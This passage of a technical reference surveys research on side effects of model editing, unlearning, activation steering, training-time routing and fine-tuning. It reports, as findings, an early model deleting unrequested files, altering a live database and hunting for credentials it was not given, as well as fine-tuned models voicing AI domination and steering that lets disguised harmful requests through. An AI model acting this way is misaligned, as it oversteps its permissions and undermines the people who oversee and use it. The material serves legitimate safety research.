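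The goal makes more sense when the old answers were wrong. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a language classifier to label toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, then used unlearning to correct it. Unlearning reduced the share of these training sentences labeled normal from 85.1 to 12.0 percent, but it also reduced accuracy on harmless sentences about the same people from 97.8 to 88.9 percent. Another method corrected almost as many of the toxic sentences but reduced accuracy on the harmless ones to 60.8 percent.

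### Removing one memorized passage

A company may only need its model to stop reciting a particular passage. This is a much narrower aim than removing knowledge of biology, because the model can keep every fact in the passage and lose only the exact wording. A model retrained without the passage would probably behave almost the same in every other respect, so nearly all the side effects must come from the method used to remove it.

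In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues worked mainly with OLMo-7B, whose training text is public. They searched ten million sentences and found 634 passages where the model, given the beginning, reproduced the next 20 tokens almost word for word.

Output Vector Editing changes a neuron's output vector, which the neuron's activation multiplies. Setting the activation to zero would remove everything the neuron adds to the residual stream, including its contribution to unrelated features. The method picks a word in the passage, finds neurons that help produce it, and alters their output vectors to lower that word's score while changing other words' scores as little as possible. It then moves to another word if it has updates left.

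With at most five vector updates per passage, the model still reproduced 24 percent of the passages in at least one of 21 attempts. With up to 20 updates, it reproduced 2 percent. With REVS, an earlier method, it reproduced 32 percent after an average of 376 updates.

Hakimi and colleagues tested for side effects at three levels. First, they checked whether the model could still complete other sentences that needed the same words. If an edit stops the model from continuing the opening of *Pride and Prejudice* with "single", for example, the model should still be able to write "single" elsewhere. Second, they measured shifts in next-token probabilities on random text. Third, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and scores on three standard tasks.

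With five updates, the broad tests found only small shifts on random text, and no task score changed by as much as 0.4 points. But the edits damaged 19.3 percent of the predictions that needed the same words, and with 20 updates this rose to 53.3 percent. REVS damaged only 4.1 percent. Removing a passage this way mainly harms other uses of its words, while removing a subject mainly harms related subjects. A general benchmark can miss most of the damage in both cases.

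The damage also accumulates with repeated edits. The researchers applied 100 requests to the same model, with up to five updates each, in three different orders. After 50 requests, perplexity had risen by an average of 1.3 from 16.6. After 100, it had risen by an average of 52.9, with a range of 1.5 to 107.7 depending on the order, and accuracy on two of the three tasks had fallen by about 15 points. REVS raised perplexity by only 2.1 on average, but left 26 percent of the passages reproducible, compared with 3.7 percent for Output Vector Editing.

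The advantage in suppressing passages did not carry over to the three other models Hakimi and colleagues tested. REVS left fewer passages reproducible on all of them. They also do not claim to have removed the information in the passages. They tested whether the model would repeat 20 particular tokens, and it might still convey the same content in other words.

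## Steering behavior through activations

Steering is easier to reverse than editing or unlearning, and an engineer can choose a different strength for each answer. But while a steering vector is switched on, it usually acts on every prompt, including those unrelated to the behavior the engineer wants to change.

### Building a steering vector

The most common recipe, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of answers that differ in one behavior. To make a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes, researchers collect several hundred questions. Each has one answer that gives in to the user's opinion and one that does not. They run the model on both and record the residual stream at the answer, after a chosen layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, writes the vector as

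v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

where hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the activations for the sycophantic answer and the other answer to question *i*. Both answers follow the same question, so the subtraction removes most of what the question contributes, and averaging over *N* pairs removes much of what is peculiar to any one pair. Every systematic difference remains, however. If the sycophantic answers were also more polite, the vector would contain some politeness.

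While the model writes its answer, a program replaces the stream *x* at each token with

x′ = x + αv

A positive α makes the behavior more likely and a negative α makes it less likely. The value of α means little by itself, because streams are much longer in some layers and models than in others. Raj therefore reports the steering strength as

|α| × (length of v) / (average length of x)

With a vector of length 5, a stream of average length 50 and α = 2, the strength is 0.2.

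How well steering works also depends on the layer. Raj tried every layer in four models with seven or eight billion weights. In three of them, steering worked best at layers 11 to 16 of 32, depending on the behavior. In Qwen2.5, it worked best later, at layers 17 to 19 of 28.

These vectors capture something about the intended behavior. In 109 settings that Raj tested on new questions, steering moved the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points, while random vectors of the same length barely moved it. Raj also scaled random vectors to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the steering vectors did. These barely moved the probability either, so the change in behavior was not a by-product of general disruption.

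### Steering with features, and the "sweet spot"

A sparse autoencoder can also provide steering vectors, without the need for contrasting examples. It produces a long list of features, each with its own vector, and an automated system labels each feature based on the texts that activate it. An engineer picks a feature by its label and adds a multiple of its vector to the stream. The AI company Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers increased the feature's activation, the model talked about the bridge.

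Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested the method on 29 features related to social bias and political views. The researchers varied the multiple from −20 to 20 and measured accuracy on MMLU and a set of medical questions. For all 29 features, accuracy stayed fairly close to normal between −5 and 5, which the researchers called the sweet spot, and dropped sharply outside that range.

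Steering had side effects even inside the sweet spot. Raising a feature labeled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10 percent and its age bias score by 13 percent, although the label might suggest less bias. Anthropic points out that a feature's label describes the texts that activate it, which may not match the effect of adding the feature to other texts.

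Steering with a feature for opposition to abortion made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 percent more often. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9 percent. This may be less of a fault than it looks, because the two opinions often occur together in political writing, and a model instructed to argue against abortion might also shift on immigration. In a small comparison, written instructions had off-target effects similar to those of feature steering. Some of the shift on immigration may therefore come from the aim of the intervention, much as making winter more beautiful also made it kinder. The change in age bias is harder to explain this way.

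Two other features gave better results. Raising "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered bias scores in all nine categories tested, and the second did so without reducing accuracy on the bias questions.

The researchers looked at only 29 of the millions of features in their autoencoder and estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, so they could have missed small losses within the sweet spot. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) gives reason to suspect such losses, reporting that steering vectors tend to make models perform worse, often to a highly significant degree, and that many papers either do not measure this effect or use methods that understate it.

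### Why equal steps do unequal damage

A limit on steering strength treats all directions alike. But a step in one direction may disturb many features, and an equally long step in another may disturb few. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into a formula. Let *h* be the activation before steering and *x* the activation afterward, both scaled to length one. If *f* is the direction of some other feature, steering changes the reading of that feature by fᵀ(x − h). Squaring this change and averaging over all the other features gives

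collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where the matrix Σ is the average of ffᵀ. This is a narrower and more technical use of the term than elsewhere in this reference, since it counts any shift in another feature, whether or not the model gets worse at anything.

Suppose there are two directions besides the target, A and B, with nine tenths of the other features along A and one tenth along B. Then Σ has 0.9 and 0.1 on its diagonal for these directions. A step of 0.2 along A has a side effect of 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036, while the same step along B has one of 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004, a ninth as large.

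A steering method can use this difference. Suppose the activation's components along the target direction, direction A and direction B start at (0, 0.6, 0.8). The method has to raise the target component to 0.6 without changing the activation's length, so the combined length of the other two components must shrink.

| Path | Steered activation | Size of change | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest rotation | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | 0.63 | 0.016 |
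| Least damage | (0.6, 0.57, 0.56) | 0.65 | 0.007 |

The least damaging path is slightly longer but does less than half the damage, because most of the reduction comes from B, where few features lie.

Nobody can list all of a real model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of hhᵀ over a sample of ordinary text, which resembles the matrix *C* that ROME uses for keys. The measure is then large for steps in directions where the model's activations are often large. It is close to zero for steps in directions that rarely appear in the sample's activations, even if some ability depends on them. If the sample contained no chess, a method that minimized this measure would do little to protect the model's ability to play chess.

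Ren and colleagues proposed a measure of relative change for model editing that uses the opposite weighting, so a given shift counts most where activations hardly vary. The two measures can therefore rank the same two interventions in opposite order.

Nguyen and colleagues found that accuracy fell as their measure of damage rose. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the correlation was stronger than −0.9 on each of the six benchmarks they tried. But they produced much of the variation by steering harder, which lowers accuracy and would raise almost any measure of the size of a change. Ren and colleagues' correlations have a similar weakness.

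A better test of the weighting compares the path of least damage with the shortest rotation, which would be the best choice if moving in every direction did equal damage. Across four models, the two methods were similarly successful at changing the target behavior. Average accuracy with the path of least damage was between 0.25 points lower and 0.33 points higher than with the shortest rotation. The formula explains why direction should matter, but accounting for direction made little practical difference in these tests.

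### How much steering survives a second test

A steering setting can look safe by luck if researchers choose and test it on the same questions. Raj therefore chose settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. The experiment covered seven behaviors: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, acceptance of correction by human operators, a preference for continued operation, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. Testing each behavior in four models and two directions gave 56 cases.

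In each case, Raj picked the value of α that changed the behavior most while keeping the loss on each of three protected benchmarks within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The benchmarks were MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). A value qualified only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval stayed within the limit. Raj then fixed the value, and it passed if it still changed the behavior on new questions and still met the limit on all three benchmarks.

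| Loss budget | Cases with a usable setting | Survived | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

When the loss in abilities was limited to 1 point, not steering at all was the best choice in more than half the cases. Of the 24 steering settings that met this limit, 23 still changed the behavior on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit on those questions.

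The survival rate for the strictest budget is low partly because the number of questions is limited. Suppose steering changed the outcome on 6 percent of a benchmark's 1,500 questions, half of them for the better. Average accuracy would stay the same, but the lower end of the confidence interval for the change would be more than a point below zero, and the setting would fail. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures may have happened this way.

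Performance fell more outside the three protected benchmarks. With the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63 percent. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average loss is hard to dismiss. Perplexity rose most where the steering was strongest.

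The difference probably arises because the protected benchmarks only require the model to choose among given answers. To solve a mathematics problem, the model has to write out many steps while the program disturbs every token, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. As with the sample that AlphaEdit protects, limiting the losses that are measured gives little assurance about performance on other tasks.

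The intended effects did not always carry over to free writing either. Raj had a language model grade answers to open-ended prompts from 0 to 4 for each behavior. The average grade for sycophancy changed as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 when the model was steered down and 2.77 when it was steered up. For hallucination, the average rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 when the model was steered in either direction, so a vector meant to reduce invented facts slightly increased them. In a few cases Llama 3.1 failed to stop writing. Raj used only 24 prompts for each behavior and did not check the grades against human judgments.

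Raj also measured how steering one of the seven behaviors shifted the other six. The cosine between two steering vectors weakly predicted the direction of the shift, with a rank correlation of 0.29, but barely predicted its size. Ong and colleagues mapped such shifts among 67 behaviors (see the section on predicting side effects).

### Side effects on related behavior

General benchmark scores can stay steady while behavior more closely related to the target changes. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tested for this with *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark previously called SteeringControl. They applied five steering methods to three models with two to eight billion weights and measured the results on 18 datasets in nine areas, including bias, hallucination, reasoning, honesty and moral judgment.

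They summarize the side effects in one number, the square root of the average squared change on all datasets outside the target area. If four scores change by 3, −4, 0 and 0 points, the result is √(25/4) = 2.5 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from canceling out, and it counts an accidental improvement as much as an accidental loss of the same size.

Steering did fairly little harm to reasoning. It did the most harm to social behavior, which includes sycophancy, favoring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Some of these scores worsened by as much as 76 percent. Steering against hallucination also shifted the models' political answers, from 25 percent toward the right to 28 percent toward the left, depending on the model. Because the models moved in different directions, a political bias in the examples used to make the vectors doesn't easily explain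 the shift.

The methods also had different side effects when used for the same aim on the same model. Siu and colleagues used two of them to stop Llama 3.1 from inventing facts. A vector based on the main direction of variation in the activations also made the model contradict the text in its prompt less often, while contrastive activation addition made it do so more often.

Siu and colleagues tried two ways to limit side effects. The first was to reject any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled. The second was conditional steering, which adds the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the prompts it is meant for. Conditional steering generally worked better against hallucination than constant steering, with side effects only slightly larger than the filter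 allowed. It worked poorly against bias, probably because the bias questions too closely resembled the ordinary instructions that the researchers used to set the threshold for steering, so the program steered too often.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should leave unchanged: general abilities, behavior closely related to the target, and that related behavior under unusual or hostile conditions. Their test case is chatbots' tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They used five methods to steer four models, each with two to eight billion weights, to refuse such requests less often.

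Steering made the models answer more harmless requests and mostly preserved their general abilities, though one method lowered Qwen2.5's MMLU accuracy from 62 to about 33 percent. The steered models also still refused most openly harmful requests. But every method made every model less safe when harmful requests were disguised to get past its safeguards, even though the researchers had designed the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests. For Llama 3.1, steering lowered the safety score on disguised requests from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36.

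Goyal and Daumé found that disguising a harmful request moves its activations toward those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests then also makes it more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones.

The smoke-detector principle suggests why this behavior is hard to steer safely. Refusing to discuss a prop knife is a false alarm, and blocking false alarms is safest with information that the defense lacks. The researchers' examples provided such information about plain requests but not about disguised ones, where a missed alarm matters most.

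Fine-tuning may make precise steering harder. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper by Raedler, Li and colleagues, compared the effects of steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. Overall scores concealed this difference.

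Raedler and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes activations vary more unevenly across directions, which entangles unrelated behaviors. This hypothesis fits Nguyen and colleagues' argument that unevenness makes some steps more disruptive than others. Nearly all the chatbots people use are fine-tuned, so a vector that works without side effects in a pretrained model may cause them in the version a company sells.

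### Steering compared with instructions

An engineer who wants shorter or more formal answers can also ask for them in the prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including written instructions and fine-tuning, for making a model express one of 500 concepts in its answers. They used two Gemma 2 models, with two and nine billion weights. At a range of steering strengths, they measured how clearly each concept appeared and the side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and other qualities.

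Side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. In both models, if a steering method made the model express the concepts more strongly than instructions did, it also caused more side effects overall. One steering method raised the expression of a concept in the larger model by 1.30 on a scale from 0 to 2, but it also caused an average loss of 0.12 on the normalized side-effect measures.

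Some loss is unavoidable in this task, because a model that has to mention an unrelated concept in an answer about cooking will give a less relevant answer, whatever method is used. Goyal and Daumé criticize an earlier benchmark of the same design for rewarding a concept's presence even in answers that make no sense. But instructions have the same aim as steering here, so the loss they cause is a rough baseline for how much the task itself requires, and the extra side effects of steering must come from the method.

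Vectors trained for the task usually did better than those computed from average activations. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, the concept often still appeared, but the answers lost more relevance and fluency than in English. One advantage of steering over instructions is that an engineer can keep raising the steering strength when an instruction has too little effect.

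Most of these tests evaluate single answers. *RealControlBench* (2026) also steers models that act as agents over many turns, and checks whether they still complete their tasks. Steering that improved reasoning on the problems used to set it up did not consistently improve reasoning on new problems.

### Emotion vectors and destructive actions

A stranger side effect comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company first released only to selected partners. Early versions sometimes took destructive steps while writing software, such as deleting files that nobody had asked them to delete or changing a live database in response to a question about it. Anthropic says this behavior was much rarer and less severe in the final version.

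To study the cause, researchers collected records of real coding sessions in which the model had taken a destructive action. They cut each record off just before that action and had an early version of the model continue from there many times, with and without steering. They steered with vectors for emotions and character traits, and with features from a sparse autoencoder.

Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less before acting and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical". These vectors represent concepts the model has learned, and the result does not depend on whether the model feels anything.

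Anthropic calls the effect of the emotion vectors somewhat unexpected and tentatively explains it by comparison with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act when they are in a bad mood. Positive emotion vectors may push the model to act immediately, while negative ones may push it to deliberate first, which gives it a chance to identify the risk. In the same experiments, the model was less likely to act destructively when it deliberated first.

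In records of the model without steering, positive emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think, while vectors for negative emotions and careful thinking were less active. This matches the steering result and makes it less likely that the result is an artifact of pushing activations outside their normal range. It doesn't establish that changes in deliberation explain the whole effect, which one could test by holding the model's written reasoning fixed while changing the emotion vector. All the sessions had originally ended in a destructive action, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a relaxed model would cause damage in ordinary work.

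The optimality challenge gives a clearer reason to expect harm from some of these interventions than from others. Vectors for careful thinking were more active in the final model than in the pretrained one, so steering away from carefulness would undo something that training had apparently added, and the challenge implies that this would do harm. The emotion vectors were about as active before this later training as after it, so someone who wanted a more relaxed assistant would have had no particular sign that training had avoided one for a reason. They would still have had reason to be cautious, because they had no good answer to the challenge, but they could not have learned from it that they should test for deleted files.

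Testing a single steering strength can be misleading, as another experiment shows. In one session, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Turning the feature down stopped the search because the model no longer considered that approach and continued by ordinary means. Turning it up also reduced the search, but because the model described the task as unsafe and declined to continue. Both effects occurred at strengths well below those that garble text.

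In some other settings, moderately raising such a feature made the bad behavior more common, but raising it further made it less common. Anthropic interprets the feature as representing both a forbidden act and disapproval of it, with a moderate increase evoking the act and a larger one triggering the disapproval. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the risky-code feature were all negative, which fits this interpretation, although even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Engineers who tested only one strength would therefore misjudge how the feature affects misconduct.

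## Making the change during training

Editing, unlearning and steering start from a finished model. If developers make a change while the model is still training, gradient descent can adjust the other weights to compensate. In the earlier example of a model with two weights, raising the first weight by 0.1 increased the loss by 0.05 when the second weight stayed fixed. If training can move the second weight freely, that weight settles at −0.09 and the loss rises by only 0.0095.

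The same calculation works for any number of weights. Let *a* be the change that the developers impose on some weights and *b* the change in all the others, and divide the curvature matrix *H* into matching blocks. Once training has found the best *b*, the rise in loss is

½ aᵀ(H₁₁ − H₁₂H₂₂⁻¹H₂₁)a

Without adaptation, the increase in training loss would be ½aᵀH₁₁a. Near a minimum, the subtracted part cannot be negative, so adaptation never makes this increase larger. Adaptation can still damage anything that the training loss does not measure.

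### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to control which texts change which weights. Backpropagation starts at the loss and passes derivatives from each part of the network back to the parts that feed into it. Gradient routing multiplies these derivatives by factors that depend on the text. A factor of 1 leaves learning unchanged, and a factor of 0 stops learning along that path. The network still makes its predictions in the usual way.

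Cloud and colleagues remove knowledge in three steps called Expand, Route, Ablate. In one experiment, the forget set was every children's story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about 20 percent of the training text. They added neurons to some layers of a model with 28 million weights and trained it from scratch. On selected words in the forget stories, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, so that the added neurons did more of the learning. Finally, they deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the rest on other stories to repair the damage.

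When the researchers had labels for only some of the forest stories, this procedure removed more knowledge than leaving the labeled stories out of training. But the model also became worse at the non-forest stories, and the decline was larger when they routed more text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, Selective Gradient Masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The earlier method blocks derivatives partway through the network, which also distorts the updates to other weights. The newer method completes backpropagation normally, then sets the gradient to zero for every weight, in all layers, that should not learn from the text.

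They used it to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training then treated three groups of articles differently:

| Articles | Reserved weights | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | On | Reserved only |
| A random tenth of the others | Off | General only |
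| The remaining nine tenths | On | All |

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. Training on the articles in the middle row had already adapted the general weights to work without the reserved ones, so removing the reserved weights does less harm. Wybitul and colleagues used this procedure to produce the separated models in their unlearning experiment.

This method has a good answer to the optimality challenge, which is to explain why ordinary training doesn't already keep knowledge of biology in a separate part of the network. The loss rewards only good predictions, while developers also want knowledge that they can remove. Because of this difference in goals, called value discordance, the method is likely to make predictions somewhat worse.

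### What the separation costs

Shilov and colleagues express the resulting drop in performance as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. With a penalty of 5 percent, their model predicts as well as an ordinary one trained with 95 percent of the computation.

They also trained models on filtered text for comparison. A weak filter left out only the articles labeled as biology, and a strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. These are the penalties, where a high figure is the goal for biology and a low one for everything else:

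| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge because they used the saved computation to train on more general articles. The paper gives the masked model's general-knowledge penalty as 5 percent in some places and 6 percent in others.

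Most of the collateral damage from masking again falls on subjects close to the forget set. Some of this damage is unavoidable, since a model that learns no biology will be worse at medicine. The weakly filtered model gives an estimate of 7 percent for that part, but this is probably too low, because the medical articles left in its training data also contain some biology. Shilov and colleagues therefore compare the models at equal performance on adjacent subjects, and find that the masked model performs worse on biology than either filtered model. They found much the same pattern when they removed military topics.

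Masking also limits the model before anyone switches off the reserved weights. So few weights could learn from the biology articles that even the complete model had an 85 percent penalty on biology. That would be a problem for a developer who wanted to give the complete model to trusted medical researchers and the reduced one to everyone else. A looser version with more reserved neurons cut the complete model's penalty to 30 percent, but it removed less biology when the reserved weights were switched off, with a penalty of 88 percent instead of 99.

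The removal was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned the models on a mixture of biology and other text until their biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. The masked model needed 350 steps, the same as the strictly filtered one. A model unlearned with RMU, which pushes activations toward a random vector, needed 50. However, the models were small, and the experiments measured losses on Wikipedia text, not the ability to help with anything dangerous.

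### What happens to mislabeled text

A filter has no effect on a dangerous text that its classifier misses, but with gradient routing, the reserved weights can still learn much of what is in that text. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

Suppose a model's prediction is *r* + *f*, where *r* comes from the general weights and *f* from the reserved ones, and the prediction should equal 1 on texts about the removed subject. With squared error, an unlabeled text on that subject pushes both *r* and *f* up in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − *r* − *f*. If labeled texts have already raised *f* to 0.9 and *r* is still 0, the remaining error is 0.1. If a filter had deleted the labeled texts, *f* would be 0 and the error would be 1, so the unlabeled text would push *r* up ten times as hard.

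This explanation requires the reserved weights to be active on unlabeled texts. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design with separate modules for forget and retain texts, where only one module is active at a time. That design failed to remove the knowledge when the labels were incomplete.

Absorption can extend beyond the chosen words. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream, but that entry also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This helps when labels are incomplete, but it could put knowledge that developers want to keep into the part they will delete.

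Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge escapes absorption. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left 20 percent of the Spanish text unlabeled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the removal, it performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7 percent of the exposure had leaked into the general weights. For a filter, the figure is 100 percent by definition. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger.

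### Leaving the text out

Filtering unwanted knowledge out of the training text avoids the difficulty of removing it from the model later. Apart from filtering errors, a model trained on the filtered text is also the reference model that most unlearning experiments lack, one retrained without the unwanted text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights. The simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms. These made up more than 8 percent of all documents. Another filter used a small language model to check those documents and kept some of them. All the models were trained on 550 billion tokens.

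The researchers tested the model for hazardous knowledge using WMDP's biology questions in two formats. In the first, the model chose among four answers, and the researchers left out questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the second, the researchers showed the model each answer separately and compared the probabilities it gave them. Guessing would score 25 percent in either format.

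| Filter | Choosing an answer | Answers scored separately | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Terms only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Terms, then language model | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The last column averages four tests, and the improvement in the bottom row comes largely from one that asks the model for the final word of a passage. On MMLU, which includes some biology, the filtered models scored 1.7 and 1.0 points lower than the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore had small side effects on these measures, and it added less than 1 percent to the training computation. But a developer who already has a finished model would have to train a new one to use this method.

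The filtered models also resisted relearning. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, and the protection lasted more than ten times as long as protection added after training. Circuit breaking, one of the methods applied after training, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. It quickly lost its effect when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. But filtering gives no protection when the hazardous information is in the prompt.

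Filtering training data also seems to work less well on tendencies than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behavior. They suggest that a filter can remove all of the few documents that contain a precise scientific fact, but a model doesn't need precise knowledge to be toxic or comply with a harmful request.

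### Steering during fine-tuning

Preventative steering is meant to stop a model from acquiring an unwanted trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed it in their work on persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or a habit of inventing facts. A program adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, which seems backward at first, and stops adding it when people use the model.

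Suppose the fine-tuning texts contain invented facts, and the model would fit them best if its activations moved by 3 units along the vector for invention. Without steering, training changes the weights until they produce those 3 units. If steering supplies all 3 units during training, training doesn't push the weights in that direction, and the model behaves normally once steering is turned off. If steering supplies only 2 units, training changes the weights to produce the remaining 1.

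Because the finished model runs without steering, its text should suffer less than under ordinary steering. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, found that the method fully preserved MMLU accuracy at every strength they tried, while steering after training tended to damage general abilities. At the strength where the model invented facts no more often than it originally had, it still had 79 percent accuracy on the new facts it was taught.

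Good scores on general tests did not mean that nothing else had changed. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, applied the method to three models with 7 to 14 billion weights while training them on texts that showed either sycophancy or invented facts. As they raised the steering strength from 0 to 3, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any series, and the text stayed coherent. But the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests changed. These are the results for steering against invented facts:

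| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, strength 0 | Strength 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 91.2% | 6.3% |

This change made the models safer, but it was much larger than the intended one. At strength 3, all three models still scored at least 70 percent for inventing facts. Most of the change in refusals had happened by strength 1.25, when that score was still above 96 percent. Chen and Arditi had found that 1.25 was enough to suppress invented facts, so the strength needed may depend heavily on the training texts.

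Steering probably restored refusals that fine-tuning had destroyed. Without steering, 61 percent of harmful requests succeeded against the Llama model trained on invented facts, but only 8 percent succeeded against the same model trained on sycophantic answers. When Tang and colleagues steered against sycophancy, the changes were smaller and inconsistent. For the Llama model, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, while compliance with unsafe prompts on another test fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent.

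Their results do not show whether preventative steering has fewer side effects than steering after training. They applied the latter to the original models, which had not learned the unwanted traits, and did not measure its effect on refusals. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning leaves the optimizer completely free to adapt, yet it can have broader side effects than any edit described so far. Betley and colleagues first reported this in 2025 in *Emergent Misalignment* and extended the work in a Nature article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). For the article, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In every example, a user asked for help with code, and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it.

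On new coding tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. Its other answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues repeatedly asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used a second language model to score the answers for harm and coherence. They counted 20 percent of the answers as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50 percent. The researchers selected the questions, so these rates do not measure how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

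Several controls narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the problem. Models that learned to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misbehavior. The most informative control used the same insecure code and changed only the users' requests, so that they asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose such as a security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either.

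Training data other than code can also cause the effect. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model instructed to be evil, leaving those instructions out of the training data. The sequences often contained numbers such as 666. The trained model gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. The effect also appeared in a model that had only learned to predict text, so it does not require the safety training that companies give their chatbots.

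### How a narrow target leads to a broad change

A common explanation is that one set of internal features influences many kinds of harmful behavior. Researchers cited by Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code strengthens a "toxic persona" feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. In other experiments, adding or subtracting persona vectors changed how misaligned the models were.

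This explains how misalignment can spread, but training could in principle have taught the model to write insecure code without strengthening such a feature. To see a possible reason it doesn't, suppose fine-tuning has to raise the score for insecure code by 10. A shift of *x* in the model's general tendency toward harm raises the score by 10*x*, because that tendency already affects many outputs. A new habit of strength *y* that applies only to code raises it by 2*y*. Gradient descent changes *x* and *y* in proportion to their effects on the score, so if both start at zero, it reaches the target at about *x* = 0.96 and *y* = 0.19, with the general shift supplying 96 percent of the increase. Setting *x* = 0 and *y* = 5 would fit the coding examples equally well, but gradient descent first reaches the solution closer to its starting point, and the training data has no examples about husbands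 or world rulers that would penalize the general shift.

The same reasoning fits the control with legitimate requests. When a user asks for flawed code for a class, the request itself makes flawed code likely, so training hardly needs to change the model's general tendency. The request plays the same role as the added vector in preventative steering. The reasoning also fits a result cited by Betley and colleagues, in which misalignment appeared only when at least 75 percent of the training examples were insecure.

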